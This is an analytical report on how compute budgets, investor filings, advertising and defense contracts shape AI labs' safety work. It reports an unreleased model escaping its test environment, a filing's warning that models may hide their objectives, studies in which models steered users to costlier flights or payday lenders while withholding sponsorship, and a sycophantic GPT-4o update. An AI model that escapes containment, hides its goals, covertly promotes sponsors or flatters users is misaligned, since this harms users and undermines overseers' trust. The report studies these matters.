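OpenAI never kept this promise, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team who spoke to Fortune (2024). They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialized chips needed for AI research, even though the team never came close to using 20%. Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

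OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months, which weakens any argument that it had three more years to make up the difference. It is unclear from the reports what total the 1–2% refers to, and OpenAI's computing power was growing. But even if that power had doubled since the pledge, 2% of the new total would have been only 4% of the old one.

These accounts come largely from unnamed people, some of whom may have left unhappy, but they agree with what Jan Leike said publicly when he resigned. OpenAI had people outside the team working on safety, so the team's share was not the company's whole safety effort. In the earlier computing example, a lab that gave safety 1–2% of its computing would have to value product results seven to ten times as highly as safety results.

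The timing suggests that sales contributed. OpenAI made the pledge just over seven months after launching ChatGPT, when it needed many of the same chips to serve a fast-growing number of users. Shortages would have put pressure on a lab with any kind of funding, but at OpenAI each chip the safety team didn't get could help serve paying customers or train the next product. Outsiders also could not see any way of enforcing the pledge. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power the team received, so customers and recruits could not hold the company to its promise until insiders talked.

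A more recent dispute shows that such things are still hard to check from outside. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### When labs accept a cost

A lab can also make a product worse, or delay it, for the sake of safety. In a hypothetical case, a lab removes material about cyberattacks from a new model's training data, which lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%.

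If the previous model scored 30%, the lab has given up a sixth of the improvement and is still selling a model that is much better at hacking than the last one. But some customers want those skills to find weaknesses in their own systems, and a rival could advertise a higher score. Limiting the model's hacking skills would do more good if the lab let anyone download it. People who download a model can train it to stop refusing requests, but they will find it harder to teach it knowledge it never learned.

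The decision would cost the lab little revenue if the model still matched its rivals at everything else, and the lab might also want to avoid blame for attacks or trouble with regulators. It would show that the lab can give up a little revenue, but not that it would make a sacrifice large enough to lose its customers.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. These steps may have been a considerable sacrifice. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the pause affected some of that training, and Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own.

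If everything OpenAI ran needed the extra 20% of computing power, the same machines would do about 17% less work. That would be a serious expense for a company that was losing money and short of computing power. However, OpenAI acted after a failure had embarrassed it, when carrying on as before might also have driven customers away. A pause before anything had gone wrong would be better evidence of its priorities.

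### What Anthropic tells investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders about this conflict between safety and sales and told them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length is weak evidence of concern, because warning investors about a risk also makes it harder for them to sue if it happens.

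Some of the warnings are unusually specific. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. The company warns that a misaligned model could undermine this work. It also expects that alignment may become harder to measure as its models get better at hiding their objectives. A catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, so insurance would not make Anthropic bear the full cost of harm to others.

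Anthropic also admits that its success depends largely on developing the best AI. Mills quotes the company's warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Many safety researchers consider that process one of the most dangerous steps in AI development because people may be unable to keep up.

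The prospectus does not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark were more explicit in a report that Anthropic published in June 2026, writing that the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. This condition is reasonable if a pause by one lab would let a less careful one take the lead. But if every lab waits for the others, none will pause, even though each can truthfully say it supports a pause.

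From its first version in 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards, but let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical blog post, describes how the company later loosened the policy. In October 2024, for example, the company replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and the group SaferAI cut Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9. The post observes that each change came at a higher valuation, but Anthropic's valuation rose almost continuously, so the same would be true of nearly any series of changes.

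### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

Anthropic says in its prospectus that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Such delays can be expensive. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that before approving a launch, a company should work out how a 90-day delay would affect its finances and decide who can insist on one.

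A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could afford one such delay. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. If revenue would have grown another 45% in the next quarter but a delayed model kept it flat, the company would forgo about $7.6 billion in sales, or about 6% of the $131 billion it had in hand before its stock listing.

Long delays would be much harder because Anthropic's customers can leave faster than it can cut its costs. Some of its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Mills reports that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others. A company with the same revenue but few fixed commitments would be freer to stop. The contracts give Anthropic the computing power to train stronger models, but also make it more dependent on selling them.

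The decision would rest largely with managers. Sharma explains that under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust that elects most of its members must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that rivals' AI already poses similar risks. This rule is useful because competition makes that argument tempting. But Sharma asks how the company would settle a disagreement, and who would make sure it obtained the approvals before proceeding.

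### Does selling AI buy influence over safety?

Anthropic's founders could have avoided most of these pressures by setting up a small research institute. But Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety research needs the most capable models, and so needs an organization that can build them and still prioritize safety. Revenue helps pay for the computing power. Supporters of this strategy add that a leading lab can hire researchers who want to work on the best models, show that safe products sell, and speak to governments with more authority than an outsider.

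There is some evidence of such influence. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and within about eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar ones. Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, since the British government had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more total citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample. But a lab that helps set the research agenda can also spread its blind spots.

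Critics reply that a lab has to race to stay at the frontier, because if it falls behind, it loses the customers who pay for its research. Its releases in turn push its rivals to go faster. Investors who put up billions for computing power also expect the lab to sell what it builds. The lab may then keep postponing the sacrifice for safety that was supposed to justify its commercial success, because each new model seems necessary for influence over the next one.

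The disagreement is partly about two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20% without the careful lab. If its presence speeds up the race enough to multiply the risk by 1.25, while its research and example reduce the risk by a fifth, the effects exactly cancel:

20% × 1.25 × 0.8 = 20%

More generally, if the lab's participation raises the risk by a fraction a, its safety work has to reduce the risk by more than a/(1 + a) for its presence to help. If participation doubled the risk, the safety work would have to cut it by more than half.

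Without Anthropic, its customers would presumably buy from OpenAI or Google, giving those companies more money for development. Someone who thinks rivals would move just as fast without Anthropic will accept even a little useful safety research as justification for taking part, but someone who thinks its success has made competitors invest more will want to see much more.

A lab could also try staying slightly behind the leaders. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models, so a follower could still do much of that work. It would be less able to study dangers that appear only in the strongest models, and its business might suffer. Anthropic experienced a mild version of this in the third quarter of 2026, when, according to Mowshowitz, its models compared less well with competitors'. Its growth slowed but was still 45% in three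 months, which suggests that a lab can briefly fall behind its rivals without losing the income it needs.

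## Advertising

People who pay for an AI model can judge the answers they get, but an advertiser pays for the attention of users, who may want something different from what the advertiser wants. Advertising can affect an AI lab in two ways. Profits from ads on an older product, such as a search engine, can fund research unrelated to selling. Ads inside the AI product give the lab a reason to want more of its users' time, personal data and purchases.

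### What Google's founders expected

In 1998, when Google was still a student project at Stanford, Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". When someone searched their prototype for "cellular phone", the top result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a company selling ads to phone makers would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also saw that people need ads less when a search engine is better, and that users would struggle to notice a small bias toward friendly companies.

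Google started selling ads beside its search results in 2000. It labels them and says they have no effect on how it ranks ordinary results, and there is little evidence that advertisers ever bought a better ranking. But the ads gradually became harder to tell from ordinary results. Google gave them a shaded background until 2013, then a small yellow label, then a green one, and by 2020 a label in plain black text.

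Emails from the US government's antitrust case against Google show subtler pressure. In early 2019, managers on the advertising side were worried about revenue and wanted people to search more. Ben Gomes, then head of search, complained that his team was becoming more involved with ads than was good for the product. Worse results can increase searches, because someone who doesn't find the right page the first time may search twice more and see two more sets of ads. The emails show that the advertising side put pressure on people who were supposed to think only about quality, though they do not prove that Google made search worse on purpose.

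### Research far from the product

Alphabet's advertising income has also paid for some of the best research in AI. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, the year Alphabet wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it. In 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and it later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins for free. Two of its researchers shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2024. Advertisers did not ask for the research, and buying search ads gives them no say in what DeepMind studies.

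The parent company's managers still have a say, and DeepMind's long attempt to win more independence from Google failed. Meta also had a protein team, which published more than 600 million predicted structures in 2022. Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time that year, and in 2023 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team to concentrate on commercial AI. Advertising profits therefore leave researchers fairly free while money is plentiful and the parent doesn't urgently need them elsewhere. DeepMind has less freedom now that it builds Gemini, a product with direct rivals.

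### How an ad gets into ChatGPT

When someone sends ChatGPT a message, one system writes the answer and another looks for an ad, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses both to find ads on similar subjects. A language model trained to select ads also reads the conversation and suggests candidates. Software discards ads that break the rules, have used up their budget or fit the conversation badly. An auction then picks the winner and sets the price. The ad appears below the answer, with a neutral introduction written by a separate model. If the ad system fails, the user gets the answer without an ad.

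OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists the information used to select ads in the first test, including the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Users can turn personalization off. Advertisers cannot read chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI said it would show no ads to users it believed were under 18, and none near topics like health, mental health or politics. Free users can refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

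The auction is a "relevance-weighted, second-price" one, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page that recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI does not give its formula. In the usual version, the seller multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won. Suppose a hotel bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, and a campsite bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the campsite wins and pays:

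2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50 per click

The weighting spares users some irrelevant ads. It also benefits OpenAI, because advertisers who pay by the click owe nothing for an ad that no one clicks.

### From a test to $3 billion

OpenAI announced its plan for ads on January 16, 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Google already shows ads in the AI summaries above its search results. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles. The first four were that advertising would support the company's mission, ads would not influence answers, conversations would stay private from advertisers, and users would control their data and always have a way to avoid ads. In the fifth, the company promised to put trust ahead of revenue and wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent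 in ChatGPT."

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9 with adults in the United States who used the free plan or Go, an $8-a-month plan. By March the ads were bringing in $100 million at an annualized rate, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. In May, OpenAI introduced a self-service tool and let advertisers pay by the click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). On August 31, it announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the annualized rate had reached $1 billion. Google's yearly revenue did not pass $1 billion until 2003, though Google did not start with a billion users. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, Battelle (2026) thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's success.

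More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that in early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualized ad revenue had been $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. An annualized rate scales up a short period to a full year, so a busy shopping day may have inflated the $3 billion figure.

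Even $3 billion a year in advertising is about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, a far smaller share than at Alphabet or Meta. That is $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so one subscriber on a $20-a-month plan brings in as much as ads shown to 96 users. OpenAI therefore depends much less on advertisers than on subscribers, and could still drop ads without serious damage.

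OpenAI is under some pressure to sell more ads. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was aiming for $2.5 billion from ads by the end of 2026. If that meant money earned over the whole year, OpenAI will miss its target by a wide margin. Even if ads had earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from the first day of the test, $2 billion from September and $3 billion throughout December, they would have brought in only about $1.3 billion.

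### What the separation leaves in place

OpenAI's design deals fairly well with the simplest danger, which is that advertisers could pay for favorable answers. They can't do this if the model that writes the answers has no information about who is advertising. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's description on trust. Other companies seem similarly cautious. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no publicly documented product that auctions space inside the text of an answer.

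The separation does not remove the financial incentive to keep people using the product. Suppose an answer costs 0.1 cents of computing power, one answer in five carries an ad, and an ad earns 1 cent. Without ads, each extra answer to a free user loses 0.1 cents. With ads, it brings in an average of 0.2 cents, for a profit of 0.1 cents, so the lab makes more money when conversations run longer, even if they ramble.

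Advertising can influence a model's behavior even if the model has no information about the ads. OpenAI regularly tests new versions of a model on some of its users. If managers consider revenue when they choose between two versions, they will tend to pick the one that keeps people talking, even if no one trained it to do so. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent is meant to prevent this, but outsiders can't check whether the company keeps it, because OpenAI does not publish the measurements it uses to choose a version.

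Some topics also bring in more ad revenue than others. A chat about flights to Lisbon can carry an ad, but one about depression can't, at least under the rules of the February test. Keeping ads out of conversations about depression is plainly right, but it means those conversations bring in no ad revenue, so a manager who had to justify a budget by that revenue would improve the travel advice first. This could cause agenda bias in product research, and perhaps in safety research if the same managers allocate computing power. Nobody has measured whether this has happened at OpenAI.

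Advertising also makes personal data more valuable. Remembering a user's past chats makes an assistant more useful and also helps the ad system predict what the user might buy. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries.

Advertisers want some kinds of safety. Few companies want their ads next to a conversation about bomb-making, and OpenAI tells advertisers that it places ads only near chats that are safe and suit their brands. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to recognize dangerous conversations and to work out which users are children. But advertisers have limited power to insist on more. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped buying ads on Facebook to protest hate speech on the platform, and Facebook's revenue for that quarter still rose 22%. Advertisers also have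 no obvious reason to care whether a future model would deceive its developers.

OpenAI updates advertisers' click counts about every 15 minutes, while a slow loss of trust might take years to show. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, this difference leads the more easily measured task to crowd out the other. OpenAI does track trust, and reported in March that ads had not affected it, but did not explain how it measures it. In August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. The phrase could mean something harmless, such as letting people ask a shop questions, but in advertising a "native" ad is one that looks like the material around it.

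### Models told to favor a sponsor

Several experiments have tested what could happen if a company let sponsors influence its chatbot's answers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as travel assistants and suggested, but did not require, that they favor certain airlines. The user then asked for a flight. Of the two available, the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the other. The team ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

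Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Most models' recommendations hardly changed when Wu and colleagues varied the commission, so the models seem to have been following a hint rather than calculating the company's profit.

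In a second test, the user asked to book a flight on a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight. None made false claims about it, but on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the models that most favored customers' interests in the first test, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

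A hint could also lead models to recommend something harmful. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten freely downloadable models and two older ones from OpenAI. The researchers instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which make short loans at very high interest, and described a user in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the other ten did in 958 of 1,000. The team counted any mention of the lenders as promotion, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this overstated the rate only slightly.

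Maier and colleagues also found an easy defense, which is for the user to ask first for a neutral comparison table. In the flight test, this cut the rate at which the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsor from 46.9% to 1.0%. The defense works only for people who suspect they need it, and a table comparing payday loans would not help someone who should not take one out.

These results are somewhat fragile. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave the model that graded the answers too little room to reason, so they measured one sponsored-flight rate at 4.7%, when the original work implied about 65%. Labs have also released newer models since. The results don't describe ChatGPT today, because its answering model gets no such hint. However, any company that builds an assistant on a lab's model can add one, and a travel site has an obvious reason to do so.

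### Whether people notice

People mostly can't tell when a model favors sponsors, which makes the favoritism matter more. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column below gives the average share of correct guesses, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

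| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

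Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. A chatbot that only listed those books first raised that share slightly, while one that argued for them more than doubled it. In the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice, the model tended to have played down the other books with faint praise or small warnings, which a reader watching only for exaggerated praise would miss.

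The labels seem to have helped very little, though the size of their effect is uncertain. The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant, but its margin of error includes a reduction of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labeled version two weeks after the unlabeled one, with different recruits.

It is not clear that the persuasion did these readers much harm. When offered a dollar in place of the book, readers the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning about the experiment, only about 5% more of them gave it up. The books cost $7.40 on average, so a bad choice mattered little. Persuasion might do more harm when people are choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment. An earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), put personalized ads inside chatbot answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that the study's 179 participants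 often failed to recognize the ads and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed ads.

ChatGPT's ads today are closest to the second row of the table, because they appear separately from the answer and the answer does not promote them. This is good evidence that the separation protects users. It also suggests how much income OpenAI gives up, since letting the model promote products could more than double the income from the same conversation if advertisers paid for each purchase. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) also raises the worry that political parties might pay to influence answers, though OpenAI's rules for the test kept ads away from political topics.

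### Flattery without any ads

A lab without advertisers can still train a model to please its users too much. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

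ChatGPT did not carry ads until more than nine months after the episode, so advertising cannot explain it. Competition for users was enough to cause it. OpenAI gave more weight to measured user approval than to experts' unease, which nobody had quantified, and advertising adds more measures of approval. To its credit, OpenAI reversed the decision within days and explained it in unusual detail. But the mistake was easy to spot because users were posting absurd examples online, and a model that was only slightly flattering might have stayed in use.

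The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had also been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. It said that in October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had set staff a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily users and time spent both matter for advertising, but a company can pursue more daily users and still truthfully say that it does not optimize for time spent, since someone who visits for two minutes a day counts as much as someone who stays for two hours.

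### Meta's research on young users

Meta has relied on advertising for much longer, and its handling of its own research suggests what an AI lab might face if most of its income came from ads. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal slides about Instagram that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. According to one slide, the app made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

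Meta replied that the newspaper had misrepresented the research. It said that the figure referred only to girls who already had such problems, and that on 11 of the 12 issues in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, teenage girls who were struggling more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The reply was fair but limited. The survey asked girls what they thought the app did to them, which is weak evidence that it helped or hurt them. But Meta had not published any of this until the leak. It then paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

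Court filings in a lawsuit by American school districts, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, describe a 2020 Meta study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants in the study, code-named Mercury, reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filings, Meta then ended the work and published nothing, and staff privately told a senior executive that the findings were valid. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed, and that it had spent years making real changes to protect teenagers.

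Meta's objection to the method was reasonable. People who give up Facebook know they have done so and may feel better because they expect to. The participants were also not specifically teenagers. But the result was plausible, since a larger independent experiment by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, published the same year, had also found a small improvement in well-being. If Meta doubted the result, it could have run a better study or published this one with its weaknesses. Because it did neither, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta was being scientifically cautious or publishing selectively, as an advertising business would have reason to do.

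According to a document that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta's team for dealing with suspicious advertisers could not take steps in the first half of that year that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta said the number came from a revenue forecast and was not a firm limit. If it did work as a limit, Meta was willing to give up at most about $135 million to stop fraudulent ads in a half-year when its revenue was around $90 billion.

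### Free access and Anthropic's pledge

The main argument for ads is that they let people use good AI without paying. Most ChatGPT users don't subscribe, and for many of them $20 a month is a lot. OpenAI says ads help it offer them better models with fewer limits. At the $3 billion annual rate, ads would bring in $750 million a quarter, or about 7% of OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so investors are still paying for much of the free service. Ads would have to grow several times over to replace that funding, and the pressures that come with ads would presumably grow too.

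Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads, including sponsored links beside the conversation. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximize the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation may be short. It then mocked OpenAI's plan for ads in Super Bowl commercials. Sam Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had ruled out the kind of ad they showed, and said Anthropic was selling an expensive product to rich people.

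Anthropic's pledge not to run ads removes a source of pressure, but Anthropic gives up less revenue by making it than OpenAI would. Its business customers would not want ads in their employees' tools, and it has far fewer free users than OpenAI to show ads to. Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing its mind, promising to explain its reasons if it did. In 2024, Altman called ads in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", and OpenAI announced them less than two years later.

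## Defense contracts

Unlike most advertisers, military clients often tell a lab what to build, and they can put their demands in a contract. They can choose the research topic, insist on using the finished system as they see fit, forbid the lab to publish, and keep it from seeing how the model behaves in use.

A defense customer that chooses the research topic directly affects the lab's research agenda. Secrecy also affects safety, because researchers who find a dangerous flaw on a classified network may be unable to warn anyone who lacks a security clearance. Without access to the network, they may not find the flaw. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security agencies. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when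 someone seems to be misusing it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the Pentagon's prompts. If the model fails there, Anthropic will learn of it only if someone at the Pentagon reports it.

### From ARPA to the Mansfield Amendment

The US military paid for much of the early research on AI, and at first it gave researchers little direction about what to study. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, and in 1962 ARPA opened a computing office under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who preferred to pick good people and let them choose the problems. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT about $2.2 million for a computing project that included its AI group, and it also became the main supporter of AI research at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The researchers worked on chess, vision, robots and language,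 mostly without any weapon in mind.

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Senator Mike Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic science, but their budgets did not grow enough to replace everything the military dropped. Congress softened the wording after a year, but ARPA's managers kept asking what the military would get for its money.

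Defense contracts also began to include targets. From 1971, ARPA paid several groups to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy met the target in 1976, and ARPA ended the program anyway. In 1983 the agency began a much larger program, Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. It organized much of its AI research around a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

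The amendment was probably only part of the reason AI researchers struggled for funding in the 1970s. Their results had fallen well short of their predictions, and George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director in 1975, would likely have demanded practical results even without the amendment. Still, after ARPA tightened the terms of its funding, research at the same universities moved toward what the agency had asked for.

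### Did the military redirect physics?

Historians have debated a larger case, the military funding of American physics after the Second World War. In the early 1950s nearly all federal money for basic physics came from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons. Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this money changed the character of the field. Physicists believed they were getting the military to pay for their own curiosity, but Forman thought the military was using them, by drawing them toward techniques and devices and away from a deeper understanding of nature.

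His main example was the research that led to the laser. Radar work during the war had given physicists the skills and surplus equipment to study microwaves, and the armed services wanted to use shorter wavelengths. They supported the Columbia University laboratory where Charles Townes built the maser, the laser's microwave predecessor. Townes had the idea for the maser while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on short waves that he chaired. Nobody ordered him to invent it, but the money and the committee put him among people thinking about the same problem.

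Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that Forman wrongly assumed that physics had a true course and that the military had pulled it off that course. Physicists had helped design the system that funded them, and the military paid for a wide range of work, including particle physics that had little to do with weapons.

Forman and Kevles disagree more about what to compare events with than about what happened. Suppose a field has 100 projects, 20 of them on microwaves, and the military then pays for 100 more, 60 of them on microwaves. The share on microwaves doubles from 20% to 40%, the kind of change that worried Forman. But the number of projects on everything else also rises, from 80 to 120, which fits Kevles's picture of a field that the military enlarged. Forman is right by the definition of agenda bias used here, since funding shifted the mix of questions. Whether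 other research lost out depends on where the extra researchers came from. If the field had only enough physicists for 120 projects, and 80 were on microwaves, the number of other projects would have fallen from 80 to 40.

AI safety is closer to this last case, because few people have the skills for it and training them takes years. A defense ministry that generously funded one kind of safety work, such as making models resist enemy tampering, could add to the field and still draw people away from other safety questions.

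### Air Force grants with and without a set topic

Economists have better evidence on what happens when a military client sets the topic. The US Air Force gives small companies research awards through a federal program, and for years it asked for particular technologies. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. Sabrina Howell and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021).

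Howell and colleagues used the evaluators' scores to compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost the same competition, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Firms this close to the cutoff should be alike on average, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. Comparing all winners with all losers would be misleading, because better firms win more often.

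Among firms near the cutoff for winning, a first award of about $50,000 in the open competitions raised the chance of getting venture capital within two years by roughly five percentage points, and the chance of a further defense contract outside the program by seven or eight points. Awards for topics the Air Force had set, usually about $150,000, had no measurable effect on either. They mainly made firms more likely to win further awards of the same kind.

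The open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of defense work, which accounts for some of the difference. But Howell and colleagues also found that the Air Force's own topics worked better when it described them more broadly, so the freedom itself seems to have helped. A client that insists on control may therefore get less useful technology, since a further defense contract is a sign that the military found the technology useful.

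The study does not show that setting the topic is always a mistake. Venture capital is a poor measure for some research, for example on jet engine coatings that only the Air Force needs, and two years is a short time. The study also did not measure anything about safety. Firms that choose their own topics will usually propose something they can sell, so open competitions would do little for research on safety questions that has no buyer.

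### Google and Project Maven

AI companies have mostly quarreled with the Pentagon over how it may use their technology. The first big dispute concerned Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. Google supplied some of the software. After this became public in March 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

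Google could easily afford to lose the contract. It was worth about $15 million at first, with hopes that it would grow to $250 million a year, according to internal emails that reporters obtained. Even the larger figure was only about 0.2% of the $110.9 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had in 2017. The company depended far more on its engineers, who could find other jobs quickly.

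In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

Military revenue can't be the main reason for the change, because Alphabet had tripled in size and needed the money even less. Google may have sincerely changed its view of the danger from rival countries, and it had been competing for Pentagon cloud contracts for years. Its staff had also lost influence. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against military work that year, but the work continued. Employee pressure had produced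 the 2018 pledge, and once that pressure weakened, nothing outside the company made Google keep it.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic has accepted military work but restricted how Claude can be used. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025, the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

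In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on directing weapons without a person in control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct weapons on its own, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The government could, for example, use a model to assemble records about millions of people that nobody previously had time to read.

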